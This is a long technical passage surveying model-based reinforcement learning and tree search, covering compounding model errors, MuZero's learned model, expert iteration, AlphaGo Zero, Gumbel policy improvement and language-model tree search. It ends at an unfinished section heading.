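In environments with discrete states, such as board games, a learned model errs by predicting the wrong next state. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the model gets one transition in a hundred wrong, after which all its predictions may be useless. The expected error in the predicted return is then at most 0.53 for a ten-step plan and at most 37 for a hundred-step plan, about 70 times as much. This bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a major issue in learning models.

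Search adds to the problem because it picks the plan with the highest predicted return, and that prediction can be the highest because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another but the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Under a looser definition, it derives a "safe horizon" within which a planner can avoid exploitation.

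### Why worse models call for shorter plans

Planning further ahead takes more distant rewards into account but also relies on more of the model's mistakes. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, combine both effects in one formula. Their program observes the result of every action in every state $n$ times, estimates a model from these observations, and plans perfectly in that model. Its score uses a discount factor such as 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of $H = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$ steps. It may plan with a smaller discount factor $\gamma$, which corresponds to a horizon of $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

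If the program knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R$, then with probability $1-\delta$ its loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$R\left[\,(H - h) \;+\; 2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,S A\,|\Pi_h|}{\delta}}\;\right]$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as $h$ grows. The second is the cost of the model's errors. It contains $h$ twice, because a longer horizon makes the values larger and also gives the errors more steps in which to accumulate.

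$\Pi_h$ is the set of policies that are optimal at horizon $h$ for some set of transition probabilities. With $h = 1$ it usually contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward. With a long horizon it contains almost every policy. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting in statistics, where a model with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in a small sample. A program that plans far ahead has more policies to choose from, and with little data it is likely to choose one that looks good only because of errors in the learned model.

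Take ten states, two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, and replace $|\Pi_h|$ by its largest possible value, $2^{10}$. The sum is then smallest at

$$h = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{2n}{13.6}}$$

With 10,000 observations per action this is about 10 steps, and with a million it is about 96, so a hundred times as much data justifies planning about ten times as far. The bound is very loose (at 10,000 observations it allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100), so only its shape is informative.

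Experiments showed the same pattern. On 1,000 random environments of this size, with 5 to 50 short recorded episodes as data, the best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, although policies were scored with a discount factor of 0.99. The best planner therefore looked two or three steps ahead instead of a hundred, and slightly further as the data grew. Jiang and colleagues also tested UCT with an exact simulator on RockSample, which has far too many states to plan for exactly. The best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A tree built from few samples evidently behaves like an inaccurate model, even when every sample is correct.

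Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tightened the bound for many problems by accounting for how much actions affect what happens next. When actions have little effect, planning one step ahead loses little. Product recommendations in a shop may be an example, if today's suggestion doesn't change tomorrow's customer.

Current learned models still show the trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning depth of a trained program on four control tasks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual six lowered the return on three of the tasks by 9% to 86% and took three to five times as long. A program also doesn't have to use a single depth for the whole environment. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that learns how much model error accumulates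 around each state and plans further where the model is reliable.

### Models that are right only about values

A model can be useful for planning without being accurate about everything. If the buttons of the ten-button lock changed colour at random after each press, a model that ignored the colours would work just as well for planning as one that modelled them. MuZero uses this idea by training its model only on rewards, values and policies.

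The theory calls such a model *value equivalent*. Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$. A model with rewards $\hat r$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$ is value equivalent for these sets if

$$\hat r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s') \;=\; r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s')$$

for every state $s$, every policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every function $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. In words, one step of lookahead under any of these policies gives the same answer in the model as in the real environment.

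Whether a value-equivalent model is enough for planning depends on which policies the equivalence covers. Suppose all the training data for the lock come from a player who always presses the correct button. A model in which *every* button advances the lock predicts this player's rewards perfectly, so it is value equivalent for that one policy. It is useless for an unguided search, which would compute a return of 0.91 for all ten buttons and choose among them at random. A search with a prior of 0.9 on the correct button would open the lock, but only because the prior already favored that button. To guarantee optimal planning, a model must be value equivalent (over whole episodes, not just one step) for all deterministic policies, including very bad ones.

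*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested this idea in an environment with a key, a door, a goal and some irrelevant moving parts. Errors on the parts of the state that affect the decision predicted planning success better than total error did, and the difference grew with planning depth. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), the version of a model with the best one-step accuracy was the worst of three at reaching distant goals. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used as input, so accuracy may not explain the difference in performance.

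### What MuZero's model gets wrong

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023, revised in 2024), Jinke He and colleagues measured how far MuZero's model is from value equivalence. They trained 30 programs on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and saved copies at several stages of training. To measure an error, they took a state from the program's own play and a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards the model predicted for the sequence, and compared the total with the real one. They left out the value function, so any error came from the model.

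The first test used the program's own policy, which had produced the training data. Predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead, but the error grew steadily up to the 5 or 10 steps over which the model was trained. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy it had learned from.

For the second test, the researchers listed all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and every possible sequence of four actions in the other two games, then sorted them by how likely the program was to choose them. In all three games, the error grew as the sequences became less likely. The pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the program's behaviour became less varied.

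The third test was whether a model can recognise a better policy than the one it learned from. Each saved model predicted the returns of the same program at every other stage of its training. Models were most accurate for the policy of their own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors in predicting the returns of the later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout when predictions covered only five steps, but clearer when they covered 50. If a model predicts a poor return for a good policy, searching more deeply with that model won't find the policy.

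### Searching with and without the prior

To see how this affects search, Jinke He and colleagues ran MCTS with MuZero's model and with the simulator, using either the learned policy prior or a uniform prior with each. They scored the leaves with random rollouts inside the model, because a good value function could have hidden the model's mistakes. The table gives the results for MuZero's model.

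| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | works after some training, far behind the simulator | fails completely | fails completely |
| Learned prior | beats the policy alone, given enough simulations | beats the policy alone, given enough simulations | improves with more simulations, but doesn't beat the policy alone |

Even in the two games where search beat the policy, the gain was small compared with what the simulator allowed.

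This is a harsh test because rollouts in Lunar Lander could run for up to 128 steps, while the model had trained on 10. When MuZero searched with its value function at the leaves, it played much better than its policy alone throughout training. The experiment therefore shows that MuZero's model can't replace a simulator, but not that its ordinary search is useless.

MuZero's learned prior keeps the search on action sequences that the program tends to play, where the model's predictions are best. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the sequences that MCTS tried under the learned prior had smaller prediction errors than those it tried under a uniform prior. This difference in error helps explain why extra simulations quickly make up for a missing prior when the search uses the simulator, but not when it uses MuZero's own model.

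How much protection a search needs from model errors depends on the game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In 9x9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed accurate for several steps but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout soon blurred or disappeared.

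Guei and colleagues then varied the number of simulations. More search kept helping in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman the score fell once the search used thousands of simulations. In Go, the value errors on deep paths were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the averages that MCTS computes were more accurate than the individual estimates. In Pong, the errors were mostly in the same direction, so averaging didn't reduce them, though the program still played perfectly.

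### What the policy never tries

This protection can also make the search miss good actions. Under MuZero's selection rule, an untried action with a prior of 0.001 has an exploration bonus of at most about 0.04 after 800 simulations. If the favoured action has a mean return of 0.5, the search never tries the untried action, however good it is.

Lowering the influence of the prior would let the search try an action with a low prior, but the model's prediction for it would probably be inaccurate, because the program has hardly ever taken it. The program then doesn't take it in the real game, so the model gets no data to improve the prediction. Random noise during training reduces this problem. In the Cart Pole and Lunar Lander experiments, noise made up a quarter of the prior at the root, so the programs occasionally took unlikely actions and recorded what happened. But noise at the root changes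 only one action at a time, and a better plan may need ten unusual actions in a row.

Jinke He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's model can improve its policy only to a limited extent. They speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the program a richer way to represent policies and values. MuZero's results in Go count against extending this conclusion to every game, because search there kept improving play far beyond the budget used in training. He and colleagues tested three small games, and they warn against generalising to programs that train their models with additional objectives.

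### Wider data and measured uncertainty

Work from 2025 and 2026 has eased this limit but not removed it. The simplest approach is to train the model on more varied behaviour. *Back on Track* (2026) does this for robots by adding "play" data with a wider range of actions to the recordings of the robot's policy. Its planner still draws candidate actions from around the policy's choice, because an unrestricted search exploits the model's errors. According to the paper, this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

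Getting varied data can be difficult. *SAFER* (2026) describes the dilemma for self-driving cars. A planner that stays where its model is accurate misses any improvement outside that region, but exploring outside it means driving badly on purpose. *SAFER* therefore tries to widen the model's coverage through its training data instead of exploration on the road.

More data from the right places doesn't always help, either. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied a planner that improves a whole action sequence by following the slope of the model's predicted distance to the goal. This planner readily finds sequences that succeed only in the model. The researchers tried two remedies:

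- They ran the planner's sequences in a simulator and retrained the model on what really happened.
- They changed each training example slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to predict the right outcome anyway. This is called adversarial training and needs no simulator.

The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is for a planner that uses the original model. The planner samples many sequences, then samples again near the best ones.

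| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's sequences | Adversarial training | Sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Getting past a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Retraining on the planner's own mistakes helped in only one of three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem came more from the jagged shape of the model's predictions, which adversarial training smoothed, than from a lack of data. Their result may not carry over to MCTS, because the sampling planner hardly exploited the original model's errors. Adversarial training also makes only small changes to recorded examples, so it teaches the model nothing about behaviour very different from the recordings.

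A search can also keep track of how uncertain its predictions are. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a paper published at a 2025 conference in its final form, added this to MCTS. Each simulation carries a variance back up the tree along with its return. At each step the variance is

$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{Var}(\text{reward}) + \gamma^2\, \text{Var}(s')$$

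where $s'$ is the next state on the path. The selection rule then uses $Q + \beta\sigma$ in place of $Q$, where $\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of the simulations through that action. With a positive $\beta$ the search seeks out uncertain actions. With a negative $\beta$ it would avoid them, which the paper proposes for learning from fixed data but doesn't test.

The method needs a second policy prior, trained to favour exploration, because the usual one would steer the search towards familiar actions. Oren and colleagues tested the method on Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of left and right moves reaches the large reward. Random play on a 50-by-50 grid succeeds about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. AlphaZero and MuZero practically never solved the task, but the versions that used uncertainty in their search did. The number of steps these versions needed grew more slowly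 than exponentially with the size of the grid. The MuZero version used a learned model, so the method can work without a simulator.

In another experiment, AlphaZero had to write short programs in a language with a single instruction. A program that copies its input to its output requires six choices among 16 memory addresses, which gives about 16 million possibilities. The uncertainty-guided version found a correct program in far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. It did better still when it judged novelty only by what a program did to its input and output, ignoring differences in the code. The method therefore depends on how well it measures novelty, and a learned model can be confident but wrong about states unlike its training data.

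Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, avoid asking the model how certain it is. They study planners that use generated video to choose a single action, and measure directly how often the training data contain each action. Their main planner uses the rule

$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a \mid x)\; e^{\hat u(x,a)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the scene, $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the data, $\hat u$ is the predicted usefulness of the action, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the planner is. The data policy plays the part of a prior. An action that makes up 1% of the data overtakes one that makes up 99% only if its predicted usefulness is higher by at least $4.6\beta$, and an action that never occurs stays at zero.

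Kim and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the planner's *regret*, the usefulness it loses by not taking the best action. The limit, apart from a term for the planner's caution, is the model's average error multiplied by a measure of how much the planner and the best policy differ on actions that are rare in the data. They use this result to test whether a decision should be trusted. In a simulated block-pushing task, decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. The visual quality of the videos didn't separate good decisions from bad ones.

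When a decision fails the test, the remedy depends on how often the action appears in the data. If the action is rare, giving its few examples more weight in training can correct the model. If it is absent, someone has to carry it out and record the result. The method also calculates how many recordings to collect. With 10,000 recordings, ten possible actions and a limit of 20 on how much extra weight an example may get, an action needs at least 50 recordings before the planner can rely on predictions about it. More simulations reduce random noise in the predictions but not their bias, and comparing more candidate actions makes the planner more likely to pick one the model overrates.

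## How search trains the policy and value function that guide it

The policy and value function in AlphaZero and MuZero learn from the program's own searches. A search usually picks better moves than the policy would pick alone. The policy then learns to pick those moves directly, and the next search starts from a better policy. This loop took a Go program from random moves to superhuman play within days. The loop works only if search improves on the policy each time and even the untrained policy produces something to learn from.

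### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called the method expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The expert is a tree search that plays well but slowly, and the apprentice is a neural network that plays fast but, at first, badly. Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
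2. The expert searches each saved position and records how it divided its simulations among the moves.
3. The apprentice trains to predict those shares.
4. The new apprentice becomes the policy prior in the expert's search.

The test game was Hex on a 9x9 board, in which two players place stones on hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The first expert was plain MCTS with random rollouts and 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 of its moves, the apprentice, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against it. When Anthony and colleagues used the apprentice as a prior in the search, the combined program won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. Doubling the simulations of plain MCTS instead gave it a win rate of only 56%.

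An apprentice trained to predict the share of simulations the expert gave each move played 50 Elo points better than one trained to predict only the expert's chosen move, even though both predicted that move about equally often. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of games. Training on shares penalizes the network little for confusing two moves that are almost equally good, because their shares are similar. It also trains the network's probabilities for every move, which the next search needs.

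Later apprentices beat experts from earlier in training. The final program, which also had a value network, played MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with a hand-made theorem prover. It won 75% of games when both programs used 10,000 simulations, and 59% when MoHex used 100,000.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, developed the same loop independently for AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. A single network outputs both the move probabilities $p$ and the value $v$. The program plays against itself with 1,600 simulations per move, and every position becomes a training example with two targets: the search's shares $\pi$, and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training minimises

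$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the value towards the result of the game, and the second moves the policy towards the search's move probabilities. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. A new network is used to generate self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far.

Plain MCTS already runs a small version of this loop in a single position. Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, describes the selection rule inside the tree and the rollout policy as one policy that the search has improved only in the states it has visited. Training a network on the search results extends this improvement to states that no search has visited.

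### Why search improves the policy

The pUCT selection rule looks like a heuristic, but the shares of simulations it produces approximately solve an optimisation problem, as Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. Let $\pi$ be the policy prior and $q(a)$ the mean return the search has found for action $a$. The problem is to find the probabilities $y$ that maximise

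$$\sum_a y(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{y(a)}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The first sum is the expected return of an action drawn from $y$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for departing from the prior. It is zero when $y = \pi$ and positive otherwise. The penalty's weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the number of simulations $N$ grows, so the search relies less and less on the prior. The solution is

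$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi(a)}{u - q(a)}$$

where $u$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Frankston and Howard (2026) explain this formula in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. The search sends each simulation to the action with the highest pUCT score, which tends to lower that score, so the scores move closer together. The solution $\bar\pi$ is the division of simulations that makes all the scores equal, and $u$ is their common value.

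The policy $\bar\pi$ is at least as good as the prior $\pi$. Choosing $y = \pi$ incurs no penalty, so its total is $\sum_a \pi(a)q(a)$. Since $\bar\pi$ has the highest possible total and its penalty cannot be negative, its expected return is at least $\sum_a \pi(a)q(a)$. If this holds in every state, the new policy's overall return can't be lower than the prior's either, because using $\bar\pi$ for only the first step can't lower the return, using it for the second step as well can't lower it, and so on.

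*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prior's average return is therefore 0.2. With $c = 1.25$, the formula gives the best action the following probability, which is also the new policy's average return.

| Simulations | 4 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
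| Probability of the best action under $\bar\pi$ | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The proof assumes that the values $q$ are correct. If the value function overestimates the leaves below a bad action, the same formula moves probability towards that action, and the policy is then trained to favor it.

A deep search makes this improvement at every state in the tree. In an example from Frankston and Howard, going left ends the game with a reward of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. A uniform policy averages −0.5 after going right, so going left looks better. A search that first improves the policy at the second choice almost always picks the 2 there. With about 1,000 simulations, it estimates the value of going right at 1.98 and assigns that move a probability of 98.4%.

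Frankston and Howard built a search that divides the simulations according to the prior alone, then computes $\bar\pi$ directly from the leaves back to the root. It can't shift simulations towards promising branches partway through, but a graphics processor can evaluate all the states at one depth together. In Connect Four, Dots and Boxes, and Othello, networks trained with this search matched those trained with ordinary MCTS in about a third of the time.

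### Too few simulations

The shares of simulations approximate $\bar\pi$ poorly when there are few simulations. In the three-action example, AlphaZero's selection rule (without its random noise) tries the first action, the second, the first again, and then the best one. After two simulations the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A policy that learned these shares would never choose the best action, and its average return would fall from 0.2 to 0, even though every value the search found was correct.

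Grill and colleagues give three reasons why search does poorly with few simulations. When the search finds a very good leaf, it can take many more simulations before the visit shares reflect it. With five simulations, every share is a multiple of one fifth. And an action that the search never tried gets a share of zero, so the training target improves only for actions it did try. They replaced the shares with $\bar\pi$ when acting, searching and training. With five simulations per move on Ms. Pacman, this scored far higher than a scaled-down MuZero, mostly because of the better training target. From about 24 simulations the two were comparable.

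Danihelka and colleagues found a method that provably improves on the policy with any number of simulations, provided that the values are correct. It uses a trick from statistics to sample actions. It takes the logarithm of each action's probability and adds a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values. The action with the highest sum is then a random draw from the policy, and the $n$ actions with the highest sums are $n$ draws without repeats.

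1. Draw $g(a)$ once for each action and keep the $n$ actions with the highest $g(a) + \ln \pi(a)$.
2. Simulate each of them to find its value $q(a)$.
3. Choose the action with the highest $g(a) + \ln\pi(a) + \sigma(q(a))$, where $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

Without the last term, step 3 would pick the top action from step 1, which is a draw from the policy. Adding the last term changes the choice only if the new action has a higher value, because the new action's sum is lower without that term. So for every set of random numbers, and therefore on average, the chosen action is at least as good as the one the policy would have drawn.

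In the three-action example with two simulations, the best action is among the two candidates 49% of the time, and the search then almost always picks it, so the average return rises from 0.2 to about 0.49. If the two draws allowed repeats, they would include the best action only 36% of the time.

Real searches return noisy values, so the method usually runs several simulations on each candidate. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it divides 50 simulations among all 16, drops the worse half, divides 50 among the remaining eight, and continues until two are left. AlphaZero's rule at the root is designed to keep the average result of all simulations high, but that average doesn't matter there because only the final choice is played.

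Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target so that untried actions no longer get zero probability. They assign each untried action the policy's average value, then raise or lower every action's probability according to its value. In the example, after two simulations that both returned 0, the untried action is assigned a value of 0.2 and gets nearly all the probability. This is correct because the policy's average return must come from the action the search did not try.

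On 9x9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move in training, while Gumbel MuZero learned with two. On Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed with four or fewer. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly exceeded the original on full-size Go and on chess. Hamrick and colleagues had found that MuZero learned nothing in Go with small searches, and the Gumbel result suggests that the failure had more to do with how MuZero used its simulations than with how few it had.

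### Go with and without a trained network

Go shows how far search gets with different kinds of guidance. Silver and Barreto credit MCTS with the first master-level programs on both the small 9x9 board, citing work from 2006 and 2007, and the full 19x19 board, citing AlphaGo in 2016. There are 6,480 possible pairs of first move and reply on the small board and 129,960 on the full board. Games on the full board also last much longer, so the result of a random rollout is less informative about its first move.

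Before AlphaGo, the best MCTS programs played at a strong amateur level on the full Go board. According to Silver and colleagues, they used hand-made features to choose moves both in the tree and in the rollouts, rather than playing the rollouts at random.

The next table gives Elo ratings from a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran with five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Zero had trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself.

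| Program | Guidance and search | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | plays its most probable move, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | networks that first learned from human games, rollouts, search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | larger networks, rollouts, search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 in 2017) | AlphaGo Zero's method, but starting from human games | 4,858 |
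| AlphaGo Zero | self-trained network and search | 5,185 |

The network alone would win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Adding search raises the network's rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

In the same paper, Silver and colleagues measured how much the networks matter when the search stays the same. They trained four networks of different designs on one fixed set of games and put each into AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because a single network runs faster, allowing more simulations.

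A network trained on human games played better at first than AlphaGo Zero's self-trained network, and it predicted professional moves more accurately. But AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player, beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

### Starting from random play

AlphaGo Zero's first network had random weights, so its priors and values were noise and its searches chose moves more or less at random. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

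The loop could start because every game produced a result. The program ended a game when both players passed or after 722 moves, and then counted the score, so one side won even if neither had played a sensible move. Later in training, a player could also resign, but the program played 10% of games to the end to check that players weren't resigning games they could have won.

1. Near the end of a game, the stones on the board mostly decide the winner, even between random players. The value function learns to judge these late positions first.
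2. Searches that start a few moves earlier reach positions with useful values, so they pick better moves, and the policy copies them.
3. With better play late in the game, the results of earlier positions become more predictable, so useful values spread back towards the opening.

AlphaGo Zero's games roughly fit this account. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of influence and territory, and after 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

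Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. The opponent is always exactly as strong as the player, so each side wins about half the games throughout training and the results stay unpredictable. Draws weaken the training signal from these results, and random players often draw in chess. AlphaZero still learned chess from self-play, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes.

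A single-player task with a rare reward has no such opponent. If the lock's code had twenty presses instead of ten, a search with 1,600 simulations and no guidance would reach only about three presses ahead, so an attempt would have to get 17 presses right by luck before the search could find the reward. In 4.9 million attempts, as many as AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, the chance of this happening even once is about one in 20 billion.

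Every attempt therefore returns 0, and the value function learns to predict 0 everywhere. When all the values $q$ are equal, the solution of the optimisation problem is $\bar\pi = \pi$, so the search returns the policy it started with. Training the policy on the search's output then never improves it. This happens even with an exact model and a provable guarantee of improvement, because the guarantee is only that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

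Single-player tasks do not always get stuck like this. Orseau and Lelis started their searches with untrained networks and learned to solve Sokoban, presumably because some of the training puzzles were easy enough to solve without guidance. Those first solutions improved the policy, which let the search solve harder puzzles. A set of puzzles that ranges from easy to hard can serve the same purpose as an equal opponent in Go.

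Another remedy is to start with a better expert. Anthony and colleagues began with plain MCTS, whose random rollouts give some signal in Hex without training. They then added the policy network, and later the value network. They say starting this way was not essential in Hex but saved a lot of computation early on. AlphaGo Fan started from human games. Novelty-guided search, which reached the distant rewards of Montezuma's Revenge, can also find the first successes for a policy to copy.

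Even after a good start, the loop can permanently lose good moves. The formula for $\bar\pi$ multiplies by the prior, so an action whose prior has fallen to zero stays at zero however good it is. AlphaGo Zero and MuZero guard against this by adding random noise at the root, though Danihelka and colleagues point out that adding noise to an already optimal policy can only make play worse. The search rule of Anthony and colleagues instead tries every move at the root at least once.

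### What training saves at play time

The Hex results allow a rough estimate of how much search a trained policy replaces. The policy network's 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, and the 56% win rate from doubling the search corresponds to about 42. If every further doubling added another 42 points, plain MCTS would need more than 14 doublings, or about 20,000 times as many simulations, to match the gain from the policy network. The network also made each simulation about twice as slow, so its advantage at equal computing time is about one doubling smaller.

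The 400,000 training moves took 4 billion simulations, not counting the games that supplied the positions. Plain MCTS at 20,000 times its usual budget would use that many in about 20 moves. The 20,000 figure is extrapolated from two win rates, and the real ratio may be larger because doubling the simulations usually helps less as a search grows.

Conversely, a program with less training can make up for it with more search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero programs on Hex boards of different sizes and found that training compute and compute at play time can replace each other according to a simple relationship. Jones had expected search at play time to be a much poorer substitute for training, and suggests that it works because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might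 come up.

Whether extra search or training takes less computation depends on how often the program will play, because extra search adds computation at every move, while the computation used for training is spread over all the program's games.

Jones trained Hex programs with 64 simulations per move and then tested them with other numbers of simulations, so all the differences in strength in these tests come from search at play time. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a smooth curve to the results and accurately predicts strength at simulation budgets left out of the fit. A designer can therefore estimate beforehand how much extra search will improve play in Hex, at least for a fixed network.

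Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago and found that the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is a larger network whose training stops well before its play stops improving. If the same held in Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been stronger with networks up to a hundred times larger and the same training time. Neumann and Gros warn that the result may not carry over, since those games are much bigger. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position, so the program can run fewer simulations per move under a time limit.

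### When search becomes redundant

According to the formula for $\bar\pi$, search leaves the policy unchanged exactly when $q(a)$ is the same for every action the policy ever plays. Search therefore still improves a policy that mixes a good move with a slightly worse one, but not one that has settled on a single best move in each state. The stuck policy on the twenty-press lock also meets this condition, so a policy that search leaves unchanged isn't necessarily good.

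Whether search improves on the policy also depends on the search budget, because a deeper search can find differences between moves that a shallow one values equally. A policy can match a search of 50 simulations and still lose to a search of 5,000.

Deep search is close to redundant in Atari, where the 2021 Muesli agent of Hessel and colleagues matched MuZero without it. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker without search, even after training on 29 million games it had played with search.

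One likely reason is that a network uses the same amount of computation on every position, while a search can use more on moves that need it. AlphaGo Zero was late to learn ladders, sequences of forced captures that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn. A beginner can check a ladder by following it one step at a time, but a network without search has to recognise the outcome in a single pass. Training a larger network for longer narrows such gaps, but in games with as many positions as Go, most positions after the opening are new to the network, and a search can still analyse the current one.

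## Search with language models and in formal proof

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which makes it a policy. Researchers have therefore put language models inside tree searches, as AlphaZero does with its Go network, hoping to get better reasoning than the model produces alone. Often this hasn't worked, mostly because the search lacked a good value function.

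### Reasoning as a tree

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, spell out the correspondence for mathematics problems.

- A state is the problem together with the reasoning written so far.
- An action is the next reasoning step, such as one line of a calculation.
- The reward is 1 for a finished, correct solution and 0 for everything else.
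- The language model is the policy prior.
- The value function is a *process reward model*, a second network that scores unfinished solutions.

The true value of an unfinished solution is 1 if some continuation leads to a correct answer and 0 if none does. The scorer estimates the probability that this value is 1. The model of the environment only appends the new step to the text, so it is exact, and model errors can't explain a failed search.

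If each action is a 20-token step and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible actions, nearly all of them gibberish. A search cannot list them all, so it samples a few steps from the language model and chooses among those. A good step that the model rarely generates may never enter the tree.

The rewards in language model search resemble those of the ten-button lock. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) assumes zero reward until the final answer. Unlike a wrong button press, though, a wrong step in an argument doesn't jam anything. The language model can keep writing fluent text until it reaches a wrong answer, so the search needs the scorer to detect mistakes along the way.

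### One choice or ten

The common alternative to tree search is *best-of-n* sampling, also called re-ranking, in which the language model writes $n$ complete answers and the scorer picks one. Best-of-n uses the scorer only at the end, while a tree search may use it at every step.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the language model gets each one right with probability 0.95, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. A greedy tree search samples three options at every step and keeps the one the scorer rates highest. Best-of-three writes three complete answers, which also takes 30 steps of text. The first column of the table gives the probability that the scorer picks a right option when the options include both right and wrong ones.

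| Scorer's accuracy | Greedy tree search | Best of three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 93.5% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| 80% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 71.9% |

Tree search beats best-of-three only if the scorer is right more than about 90% of the time, but this threshold depends on the policy. If the language model gets each step right only half the time, a complete answer is almost never correct, and tree search with a scorer that is right 80% of the time succeeds 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for best-of-three. So tree search helps most on problems the language model almost never solves in one attempt, provided the scorer is still accurate on them.

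The calculation flatters tree search in one respect, because it assumes that the scorer judges a half-finished solution as well as a finished one.

### How good the scorer has to be

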